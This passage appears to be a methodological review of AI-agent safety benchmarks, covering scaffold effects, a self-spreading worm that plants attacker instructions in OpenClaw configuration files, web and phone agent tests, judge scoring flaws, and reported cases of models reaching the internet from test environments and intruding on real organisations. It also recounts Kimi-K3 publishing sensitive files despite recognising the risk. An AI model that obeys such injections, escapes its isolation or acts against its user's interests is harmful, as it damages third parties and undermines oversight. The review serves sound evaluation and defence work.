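A model's provider can also end a trial before the input reaches the model. In a version of their experiment where untrusted text was read aloud to the model, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 50.5% for Qwen3.5 Omni-Plus without defenses, which corresponds to 198 successes in 392 trials. One of their seven attack templates imitated the markers that separate messages in a chat, and the provider's interface rejected all 56 trials that used it. If the rejected trials were counted as failures, the attacks succeeded in 59% of the 336 trials that reached the model.

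Customers of that provider benefit if it consistently rejects such text. But the rejections don't show how the model responds to the text, and another company serving the same model might let it through. The rejections also lowered the baseline against which the researchers judged their audio defence, which probably made the defence look less effective than it was.

Some rejections have nothing to do with security. When the researchers turned long tool outputs into single pictures, many exceeded the 8,000-pixel limit of Anthropic's interface, so Haiku never received them. Its attack success rate was 0% with both plain text and single pictures, so the attack results did not reveal the problem, but its utility score fell from 90% to 14%. Splitting the pictures into pages raised the utility score to 99%.

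### The same model in different scaffolds

Scaffolds differ in their prompts, tools and limits, so changing the scaffold changes many settings at once. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 models in up to five scaffolds on 212 software tasks that each contained an opportunity to do harm, such as leaking a password or installing an unsafe package. Some of the harmful instructions came from the user and others from files or tool outputs. It paired each task with a harmless twin that tested capability, and scored safety only on tasks whose twin the agent completed in all four attempts. A task counted towards the attack success rate (ASR) if the agent did harm in at least one of four runs.

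GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did harm in 58 tasks (an ASR of 28.4%) in the simple scaffold Mini-SWE-agent and in 157 tasks (77.0%) in OpenAI's Codex. It passed 204 of the 212 capability twins (96.2%) in both scaffolds, so lack of skill can't explain the difference.

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
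| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | not tested | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |

A tester who used only Mini-SWE-agent would conclude that GLM-5.3 was as safe as Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, GLM-5.3 did harm about twice as often. But GLM-5.3 is an extreme case. Its highest and lowest rates are almost 49 points apart, while no other model in the study varied by more than 15 points.

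Feng and colleagues suggest that instructions to persist are part of the explanation. Codex's system prompt tells the agent to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such instruction. In their example, a user asked Kimi-K3, running in Codex, to finish some code, make a set of customer-support files downloadable without a login, and publish the release. Kimi-K3 recognised that this would expose sensitive data to anyone with the link, and considered pausing. It then reasoned that it couldn't really stop to ask, because Codex's approval policy was set to "never" and it had instructions to work autonomously. It made the change, published the files and recommended a security review in its final report.

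In another run of the same task, Kimi-K3 decided that the instruction to work autonomously did not override its judgement about safety, and it stopped. The prompt made stopping less likely but did not rule it out. If a model stops when it sees a risk, part of its good score may come from a scaffold that didn't tell it to keep working.

This example does not explain GLM-5.3's results. Kimi-K3's ASR was only four points higher in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 scored 45.5% in Pi, which also lacks the instruction to persist, so something else must explain the 17-point gap between Pi and Mini-SWE-agent. The scaffolds also differed in their tools, and Mini-SWE-agent set the randomness of GLM-5.3's output to the minimum, while the others left it to the provider. Adding Codex's instruction to Mini-SWE-agent and changing nothing else would measure the instruction's effect directly.

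Mini-SWE-agent also had limits that could have prevented harm. It normally allowed 40 calls to the model per user request and 30 seconds for each command. If an attack needs 45 calls, a limit of 40 protects the user only until somebody raises it. GLM-5.3 could usually do the ordinary work within these limits, as its results on the capability twins show, but a harmful route can take longer than the harmless one. Feng and colleagues avoided a related error by rerunning attempts that ran out of time, so that they didn't count an agent as safe because it was slow.

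Other settings in the study made the agents look less safe than they might be in use. The researchers turned off permission checks in Claude Code. In Codex, they turned off approval requests and the built-in sandbox, which limits the files and systems a program can reach. They warn that their results do not describe either product with its stricter protections on. Turning those protections on creates a different problem, because testers must then decide how a person would respond to each request. A test that automatically refuses every request will record less harm than would occur in an office where people click "approve" without reading.

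### A sandbox that nobody had switched on

A protection can work perfectly in a test and still protect almost nobody, as *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The researchers built a worm, an attack that spreads from one agent to the next. An infected agent sends another agent a message, such as a friendly setup guide, that persuades it to add the attacker's instructions to its configuration file. OpenClaw loads this file at the start of every session, so the agent runs the attacker's command after each restart and passes the instructions to other agents. The full chain succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models.

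The researchers then tested two of OpenClaw's built-in controls on four of the models. The first restricts or blocks shell commands, the typed commands that run programs. The second runs all of the agent's tools in a sandbox whose files disappear when the session ends.

| Stage | No control | Shell commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saves the attacker's instructions | 79% | 75% | 0% |
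| The attacker's command runs after a restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| The agent passes the instructions on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three stages succeed | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Both controls have an overall ASR of zero, but Zhang, Wei and colleagues call the zero for shell restrictions misleading. Agents save files with a separate tool, so most still became infected and infected others. The score was zero only because the test counted an attack as successful only if all three stages succeeded, and the control blocked one of them. An attacker whose command did not need the shell could use all of these infected agents.

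The sandbox does prevent lasting infection, because the agent's changes to its configuration file never reach the real copy. However, the result of zero infections does not show that the agent ignored the message. The scorer looked for the attacker's files on the host computer, so it would have counted an agent that obeyed the message inside the sandbox as safe.

To find out whether people use these controls, the researchers collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find on GitHub on 27 April 2026. They found 104 files and could read 82 after removing duplicates. None had the sandbox switched on, and only three restricted shell commands. Fifty-one required authentication from anyone connecting to the agent, but that doesn't stop the worm, which arrives as a message to an agent that is already running.

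These files are not a random sample of the 40,000 or more active copies of OpenClaw. Many were templates or backups, and the original 104 included only 14 active deployments. People who publish their configuration may also be less careful than those who keep it private, and some operators may isolate the whole program in ways that do not appear in the file. The survey is still good evidence that people commonly leave the sandbox off, and it does not support the assumption that a typical user has the protection that worked in the test.

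Protective prompts were also rare in practice. The strongest one the researchers tried told the agent never to change its own configuration files in response to a message, web page or add-on. It lowered the worm's ASR from 65% to 37%. The researchers describe it as the strongest protection they found in any public configuration, but report that fewer than five of 393 community templates used it.

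### Isolation that was missing or failed

The network around a test can block an attack for reasons that don't apply outside the test. Zhang, Wei and colleagues also tried their worm on another agent program, Hermes Agent, which refuses to open web addresses on the local computer or a private network. One version of the worm spreads through a web page, which would have had such an address if hosted inside the isolated laboratory. They left that version out. If they had run it and counted the blocked visits as failed attacks, its success rate against Hermes would have been 0%, even though a real attacker could put the page at an ordinary public address.

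Testers also rely on isolation to keep an agent away from real systems. While the isolation holds, the agent can't harm outsiders whatever it tries, so the absence of outside harm is only weak evidence of the agent's restraint. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several cases in which this isolation was missing or failed during hacking exercises like the one at the UK institute.

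Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises run with an outside testing company, Irregular. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In six runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic states that the models used "an open path" and did not deliberately try to escape. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

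The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not discover them until it reviewed 141,006 runs in late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either. The post does not report how many of the runs had an open connection, so six out of 141,006 does not measure how restrained the models are.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had also reached the internet during exercises at Irregular. A model attacked a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target. OpenAI attributes the access to a misconfiguration and says the incident did not involve a sophisticated sandbox escape. The disclosure also covers the UK institute's July incident, in which the testers had deliberately enabled internet access.

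The exercises at Irregular had no barrier between the models and the internet, by both companies' accounts, but the models that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, got past one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that during internal tests in July, OpenAI's models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet". They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's.

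Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish inner protections (the model's own restraint) from outer protections (the barriers around it). They argue that testers of hacking skill rely too much on inner protections and must keep testing the outer ones against the agents they have to contain. A missing barrier is easier to find than a weak one. A tester can try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine before the first run, and Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. Testers have to attack a barrier to find out whether it is weak. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose giving an agent a budget, such as $10,000, to break the test environment, and treating the environment as effectively secure if the agent fails. A more capable agent might succeed with the same budget, so testers would need to repeat the exercise with each new model.

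These incidents also show why a test without safeguards can exaggerate a product's danger. Both companies had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In its July post, Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. In its later, more cautious assessment of such incidents, Anthropic says the safeguards would "add a layer of defense". Replaying the runs in a secure simulation with the safeguards on would test both statements.

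### When a setting counts as a defence

A developer could object that safety tests should cover the whole product customers buy, not just the model. On this view, if the product comes with a sandbox and a prompt that makes the agent ask before it sends money, testers should include both and credit the product for the harm they prevent. Results obtained without them wouldn't reflect the risk any customer actually faces.

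This is right as long as the developer names the setting in the claim and the deployed product uses the same setting. OpenClaw's sandbox is a structural protection, but only when it is on, so an accurate claim is "With its sandbox on, OpenClaw discards the worm's changes when the session ends." An operator who reads this knows to check the sandbox setting. The broader claim "OpenClaw resists the worm" is false for every configuration in the survey.

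Keeping a setting on can be harder than choosing it, because many protections get in the way of work. Zhang, Wei and colleagues cite an OpenClaw operator who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and then relaxed the control. The sandbox can also get in the way, since it presumably discards the changes a user wants along with the worm's. A company that wants an agent to work overnight has a reason to tell it not to ask questions, as the researchers did with Haiku.

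A setting can also fail while it appears to be on. In one bug report that Zhang, Wei and colleagues cite, a user who chose "Always Allow" for a single harmless command unintentionally gave permission to the whole shell. In another, a security setting had no effect in one version of the program. The configuration file may therefore be wrong, so operators need to try a forbidden action on the running system. Zhang, Wei and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw ship with the sandbox on, so that removing it is a deliberate choice.

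If customers can change a setting, testers should measure the agent with the values that customers are likely to choose. For GLM-5.3, this means reporting the attack success rate in each scaffold, which ranges from 28.4% to 77.0%, because an average would not describe any of them. For OpenClaw, it means reporting the 65% without the sandbox as prominently as the zero with it, at least until more operators turn the sandbox on.

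## Agents that avoid harm because they cannot act

An agent can try to follow an attacker's instructions and still do no harm because it clicks the wrong button, loses its place or runs out of steps. A test that measures only damage gives this agent the same score as an agent that ignored the instructions.

### Web agents that started attacks they couldn't finish

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web-browsing agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The attacker could only post what any user can post, such as a code issue or a forum comment. Its goals included deleting the user's project and changing the user's email address, and the researchers checked that every goal was achievable. In each of 84 cases, a language model judged whether the agent had started following the attacker's instruction, and code checked whether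 the site ended up in the state the attacker wanted.

Agents started on the attacker's instruction in 16 to 86% of cases, depending on the model and scaffold, but completed the attacker's goal in only 0 to 17%. The table shows some of the results for agents with no added warning in the system prompt. The last column is the completion rate divided by the starting rate.

| Model | Started | Completed | Completed, as a share of started |
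|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 2.4% | 7% |

A later abstract of *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence". The researchers labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that it often clicked on unrelated parts of the page while still reasoning about the attacker's goal. The completion rate does not capture this behaviour. GPT-4o with a warning in its prompt started carrying out 17% of the attacks in one setup, and GPT-4o-mini started 54% in another, but neither completed any.

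Incompetence probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Some agents went back to the user's task partway through. Half of the attacks hid the attacker's goal in a long web address, and Claude worked from screenshots that may not have shown the whole address. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started on 81% of those attacks and completed none, perhaps because it never saw the rest of the instruction.

Later researchers found other reasons for low scores on WASP. *ceLLMate* (2025), which proposes a sandbox for browser agents, reports similarly low completion rates and warns that WASP's static attacks no longer test defences much. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent could do one of the user tasks, posting a comment on an issue, without reading the description that contained the payload, and rewrites the task so that the correct comment depends on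 the description. This flaw can't explain the gap in the table, because an unread payload lowers the share of attacks that agents start, not the share they complete after starting.

Agents have also become more capable. The WASP models completed between 2% and 21% of ordinary tasks on the same sites. In V3AST-Bench, the 2026 test of coding agents in different scaffolds, ten of the eleven models completed at least 83% of the harmless tasks in all four attempts, whichever scaffold they used. The figures don't measure progress directly, because WASP used web tasks and V3AST-Bench used coding tasks. But testers can no longer assume that a coding agent will lack the skill to carry out an attack.

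### Safe actions, unsafe actions and failures to act

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces PhoneSafety, a benchmark designed to separate good choices from failures to act. It contains 700 moments from real phone use, in more than 130 apps, at which the agent's next action decides whether something goes wrong. At each moment, the agent receives the user's request, the recent history and the current screen, and chooses one action. For example, the user has asked for a song and the screen shows a page selling a subscription. Asking the user before paying is safe, tapping the subscribe button is unsafe, and doing something irrelevant, such as leaving the page, counts as neither.

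A test that reports only how often the agent avoided the unsafe action adds the safe choices and the failures together. Tang and colleagues therefore also calculate conditional safety, which leaves the failures out:

$$\text{Conditional safety} = \frac{N_{\text{safe}}}{N_{\text{safe}} + N_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

The table shows results for five of the eight models on the 684 cases that a program could score. "Harmless" is the sum of "safe" and "neither".

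| Model | Score on ordinary phone tasks | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Harmless | Conditional safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% | 88.0% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 75.4% | 60.3% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 58.5% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% | 66.7% |

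AutoGLM 9B was harmless in 90.5% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89.6%, so a test that measured only harm would rank them about equal. But Gemini chose the safe action in 62.0% of cases and AutoGLM in only 19.0%. AutoGLM took about 130 safe actions, 65 unsafe ones and 489 that were neither. If it learned to operate every screen and kept choosing as it does now, a third of its actions would be unsafe, compared with one in seven for Gemini.

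GELab-Zero took far more unsafe actions than either the most or the least skilled model in the table. It could often find the relevant controls but usually pressed the wrong one. Harm may therefore rise and then fall as agents improve, although eight models are too few to establish this. Across all eight, scores on ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly with taking any relevant action (0.906) but only weakly with conditional safety (0.239).

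The researchers also deliberately made some models less capable by removing the screenshots from 200 cases. The agents then looked safer, because their average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. But actions that were neither safe nor unsafe rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Conditional safety, the share of the remaining actions that were safe, hardly changed, going from about 80% to 82% when calculated from these averages.

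The "neither" category doesn't measure only inability. When the researchers gave Gemini a prompt that allowed it to act without asking whenever the user's instruction was clear enough, its share of such actions rose from 30.0% to 46.5%, and a new prompt can't have changed its underlying skill. In other cases, an agent asked the user what to do when the answer key required it to tap a particular button. When Tang and colleagues recounted all 98 of these cases as safe, no model's safe rate rose by more than 4.8 points.

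### Checking each task with a harmless twin

PhoneSafety can isolate a single action because it starts at the risky moment. In a longer task, the agent may fail before it reaches that moment, so testers need separate evidence that it could have completed the task. In V3AST-Bench, the capability twins provide this evidence.

Feng and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how many errors an online service recorded in the past week. The query tool's description contains an instruction to attach the agent's environment variables, which include passwords, to every query. In the harmless twin, the user asks the agent to attach a file of public sample settings to the same query and report the error count. An agent that completes the twin can attach settings and run the query. If it leaks no passwords in the risky version, inability to use the tool is unlikely to be the reason.

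The attack success rate (ASR) covers only the set $E$ of tasks whose twin the agent completed all four times. Let $z_{i,k}$ be 1 when run $k$ of risky task $i$ did harm and 0 when it did not. The highest of a task's four values is then 1 if any run did harm, and the ASR is the average of these highest values:

$$\text{ASR@4} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E}\max_{k=1,\dots,4} z_{i,k}$$

In the Mini-SWE-agent scaffold, the small model Qwen3.5-4B passed the twins of 132 of the 212 tasks (62.3%) and did harm in 129 of those 132, an ASR of 97.7%. Counting the other 80 tasks as safe would have lowered its ASR to 129 out of 212, or about 61%. The same calculation for the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol gives 127 out of 212, or about 60%. The two models would look about equally safe, although GPT-5.6 Sol's ASR on the tasks it could do was only 60.8%.

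Qwen3.5-4B's rate may be unusually high because of how Feng and colleagues built the benchmark. They tested each pair of tasks on this model in the same scaffold, and aimed for pairs in which it did harm in the risky version and completed the twin. They excluded the trial runs from the final results, but the selection still favours tasks on which this model does harm.

### Harm that increases with skill

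An agent with no inclination to refuse can still score zero for harm if it is unable to complete the tasks. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave agents 253 openly harmful tasks, such as falsifying a company's audit records. They divided the unsuccessful attempts into refusals and capability failures, in which the agent tried but got stuck. Refusals made up 88 to 96% of the unsuccessful attempts for six of the seven main agents, but only 28% for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

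As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified not to refuse. It refused none of the 253 tasks and completed none of them. Its attack success rate of zero was better than that of some models that refused nearly everything. The modified model did achieve 5.9% of the individual steps checked, so it may have done some partial damage that the zero doesn't show.

The method counts any unsuccessful attempt without an explicit refusal as a capability failure, so it can mistake an agent that recognised the harm and silently stopped for an incapable one.

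*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, November 2026) shows this kind of protection shrinking within a single model. Coding agents controlled a simulated robot arm in 36 tasks. In some, a malicious user asked for something prohibited. In others, a well-meaning user asked for something dangerous, such as switching on a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. In the rest, an email or another outside source contained a prompt injection. Sun and Zhang ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

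| Reasoning effort | Dangerous request by mistake | Malicious user | Indirect injection | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70.6% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 72.2% |
| Medium | 76.5% | 62.5% | 81.8% | 75.0% |
| High | 94.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 94.3% |

The model caused harm in 26 of 36 runs at low reasoning effort and 33 of 35 at high effort. It never refused or asked for confirmation at any effort level, so every harmless run was a failed attempt. In these tasks, more reasoning seems mainly to have helped the model finish rather than notice the danger. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 6 to 39 percentage points, so it is more certain that harm increased than by how much.

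Indirect injection already succeeded around 90% of the time at low effort, and more effort didn't raise that rate. Some of these attacks required very little skill. In one, an email got the agent to lower a joint's rotation limit in the robot's settings, and the test counted the changed number as a success without any movement of the arm.

### Weaker agents that do more harm

Other evidence suggests that skilled agents are usually safer. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 496 tasks involving malicious users, indirect injections, false memories, malicious add-ons and ordinary requests with no attacker. A language model scored each run for outcome safety (whether harm occurred), awareness (whether the agent recognised the attack) and utility (whether it did the user's legitimate work). The models' overall security scores correlated with their utility scores at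 0.94.

Part of this correlation is built in, because utility has a weight of 0.2 in the overall score for three of the five groups of tasks. But the result hardly changes when outcome safety is used alone, since its correlation with utility is about 0.93, calculated from the published averages. A more serious problem is that the scoring guide for utility rewards completing the user's work "without unsafe execution", so an agent that does harm may lose points on both scores. Measuring skill on tasks with no attack would give a fairer comparison.

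The harm rates don't have this problem. GLM-4.7-Flash, which had one of the lowest utility scores, caused unsafe outcomes in 61.7% of tasks on average, compared with 12.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest utility score. The gap was similar in the tasks with no attacker, where the rates were 61.8% and 20.0%. In those tasks, the user's request was ambiguous or hard to undo, and a careless agent could do harm just by guessing what to delete.

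This is compatible with the results from WASP and the robot study, because the skill needed to do harm varies widely. Deleting a project through GitLab's menus takes several correct steps, and the user is protected if a weak agent fails at any of them. But when an add-on contains malicious code, the agent only has to run it while doing the user's job, and a weak agent may fail to spot the danger. A tester who finds that weak models look safe should therefore check how many steps the attacker's goal takes.

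### Safety without recognition

Li, Wang and colleagues argue that an agent's safety is "incidental rather than intentional" when it avoids harm without recognising the attack. They predict that small changes to the attack could make such an agent fail. Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored above 95 out of 100 for outcome safety against indirect injections but below 25 for awareness.

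Lack of skill can't explain this example, because Sonnet 4.5 also completed the user's task in 88 to 95% of those runs. The awareness score may not be much evidence of its reasons either. The evaluators describe a run as a sequence of requests, tool calls, results and replies, so an agent that ignores a hidden instruction without comment and continues its task shows them little sign of awareness. Training a model to disregard instructions in data could produce this behaviour.

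The paper's results allow a partial test of the prediction, because the experiments used several wordings of the injection. One was an instruction to ignore previous instructions, and another was presented as an important message.

| Model | Awareness, "ignore" wording | Unsafe outcomes, "ignore" wording | Unsafe outcomes, "important" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.2 | 7.2% | 39.2% |
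| GPT-5.4 | 49.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.9 | 0.6% | 24.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.8 | 2.8% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2 | 3.9% | 4.4% |

The prediction holds for Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5, whose low rates of harm rose sharply with the new wording. It fails for Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest awareness in the table and whose rate of harm barely changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest awareness and the largest increase in harm. The attacks were static, so Sonnet 4.5 might still do badly against an adaptive one, but its low awareness is not good evidence that it would.

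Recognizing a risk also doesn't guarantee safety. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that had to rename some files with an add-on and noticed that the add-on's program looked suspicious. It tested the program on copies of the files, in a folder it called a sandbox, then rejected the program and renamed the files itself. But the sandbox was an ordinary folder, which doesn't restrict what a program can do, and the test had already written ten junk files to the user's real workspace. In another of their examples, Kimi-K3 published customer-support files it had recognized as sensitive. These examples are individual runs reported without a rate, so they show that recognizing a risk can fail to prevent harm, but not how often it does.

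Safety that depends on an agent recognising an attack can fail when the attacker disguises it. In *AgentCanary*, moving an add-on's malicious actions from its readable description into its program files cut Sonnet 4.5's security score for such attacks from 84.4 to 31.6. A tool filter prevents an agent from sending email however well an attacker hides the request, because it does not depend on detecting the attack. Whether the agent recognised the attack is therefore a poor criterion for deciding whether a protection is incidental. A better test is what prevented the harm and whether that would still work if the attack changed or the agent improved.

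### What conditioned rates leave out

Counting only the tasks an agent can do avoids giving it credit for incompetence, but makes agents harder to compare. Qwen3.5-4B's 97.7% comes from 132 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.8% from 209, and the larger set presumably includes harder tasks. Suppose two agents each do harm in half of 100 easy tasks. The first can do only those tasks, so its harm rate is 50%. The second can also do 100 hard tasks and does harm in 20 of them, so its rate is 35%. The second looks safer, even though both do harm equally often on the tasks they can both do.

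Testers can avoid mistaking inability for safety by comparing agents only on tasks that both can do. Feng and colleagues did this for two versions of Claude Opus and found that the success rate of attacks hidden in files and other outside content was 40.4 percentage points lower against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.6. However, few tasks may remain if one of the models is very weak. In PhoneSafety, Tang and colleagues selected 102 cases in which the safe and unsafe actions were taps on clearly separate parts of the screen. AutoGLM hit neither target in any of them, so it had an unsafe rate of zero and no conditional safety score.

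The requirement to pass a twin four times out of four is also strict. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a twin on each independent attempt will pass all four only 66% of the time. The score excludes the other 34% of such tasks, along with any harm the agent did in their risky versions. That harm matters because an attacker needs only one success. For Qwen3.5-4B, the share of all 212 tasks with at least one harmful run could be anywhere from 61%, if it did no harm in the 80 excluded tasks, to 99%, if it did harm in all of them. Testers could report harm in the excluded tasks separately.

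An agent may also fail a twin by refusing it. If an agent won't send even the public sample settings, it fails that twin, and the corresponding task is excluded from the score. If the same caution would have stopped it from leaking the passwords, the exclusion removes a safe result and makes the agent look more dangerous than it is. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't distinguish refusal from inability, and that someone would have to read the runs to tell.

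Passing a twin doesn't always show that the agent could have done the harm, either. The twin of the error-count task does test this ability, because it includes the same kind of transfer that leaks the passwords. In another pair, the user wants to resolve a conflict between two software packages, and an injected instruction tells the agent to upload private settings first. The twin keeps the conflict but removes the upload, so it tests only whether the agent can do the user's job. This probably matters little here, since uploading a file is easy, but for an attack with many steps, testers would need a twin that includes harmless versions of those steps.

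## Scores and detectors that respond to the wrong thing

A harmless twin can show that an agent was able to do the harm, but the rule testers use to score the agent's runs may still reward something other than safety. Similarly, an attack detector can score almost perfectly by responding to some accidental feature of the test attacks.

### A judge that always answers "unsafe"

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four agent-safety benchmarks by running them on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model could serve as a safety monitor by having it label each of 571 records of other agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The correct label is "unsafe" for 301 of them (52.7%).

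R-Judge's headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of the unsafe records that it catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a judge answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. If a share $p$ of the records is unsafe, the same share of its verdicts is right, so its precision is $p$ and

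$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

With $p = 0.527$, the judge that reads nothing scores 0.690. If 90% of the records were unsafe, it would score 0.947. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored below 0.690, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records and caught about 55% of the unsafe ones, calculated from the published rates. Llama 3.1 8B caught nearly all the unsafe records but cleared only 4% of the safe ones. Both have an F1 of about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama. The judge that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.5. A company that chose its monitor by F1 alone could end up with one that flags almost everything.

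AgentHarm, another of the four, gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each task they complete, so a failed attempt counts as safe, just as a refusal does. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that Wang, Han and colleagues compared across benchmarks, but the score doesn't distinguish refusals from failed attempts.

### Outputs that the scorer cannot read

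InjecAgent shows a model prepared tool results that contain an attack. Its scoring rule can find the model's tool call only if the answer follows a fixed format. In the audit, o3-mini gave a valid answer in all 300 cases, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 116 (38.7%). Llama resisted the attack in 37 of those 116 (31.9%). Nobody knows what the other 184 answers would have led to in a working agent.

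Testers can still put limits on the result. If a model resists $r$ attacks among $v$ valid outputs in $n$ cases, they can count every invalid output first as a successful attack and then as safe:

$$\frac{r}{n} \;\le\; \text{share resisted} \;\le\; \frac{r + (n - v)}{n}$$

The distance between the two limits is the share of invalid outputs.

| Model | Valid outputs | Resisted, valid outputs only | Invalid counted as attack successes | Invalid counted as safe |
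|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7% | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.0% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 82.7% | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |

A tester who counted invalid outputs as safe would rank Llama 3.1 8B above Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though Gemini resisted more than twice as often in readable answers. Leaving out invalid outputs can also mislead. It gives GPT-4.1 nano a resistance rate of 94.0%, which makes it look safer than o3-mini. But GPT-4.1 nano's rate could be anywhere from 77.7% to 95.0%, depending on how its invalid outputs are counted, so the data don't show which of the two resisted more often.

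Weaker models tended to produce more invalid outputs, so counting these as safe usually raises their safety scores most. An invalid output does no harm in the test, but a scaffold that asks the model to try again would give it another chance to obey the attacker. Reading a sample of the invalid outputs would show how many were garbled attempts to obey.

### Benchmarks that rank models differently

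*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and would average 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. The paper reports a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the 11 models with complete results, and finds no evidence of agreement.

However, the AgentDojo column of their results may be reversed. It lists an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all three have 0% on InjecAgent, which also tests prompt injection. In *AgentCanary*, the two injection wordings compared earlier caused unsafe outcomes in at most 0.6% of Opus 4.6's runs. Li, Fung and colleagues attribute the 100% to highly capable agents following every instruction, including injected ones. They also point out that the rankings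 were similar across AgentDojo's workplaces, but the rankings would be just as similar if the scores were reversed. Recalculated from the rounded published rates, W is 0.15 to 0.19 with the column as printed and 0.45 to 0.56 with it reversed, depending on how ties are handled. InjecAgent could contribute little to any ranking, since ten of the 11 models had an ASR of zero on it.

The audit by Wang, Han and colleagues is better evidence of low agreement. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, on 18 to 21 models. For R-Judge, they used the share of safe records that a model judged safe. The correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Their first seven models had suggested a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but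 it disappeared in the larger group. A quarter of random groups of seven from the 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

These benchmarks can all be valid despite their low agreement, because they measure different things. R-Judge measures whether a model recognises danger in somebody else's records, AgentHarm whether it carries out a user's harmful request, and InjecAgent whether it obeys a third party's hidden instruction. A model may be good at one of these and bad at another, so it is a mistake to use any one of the scores as a general safety ranking.

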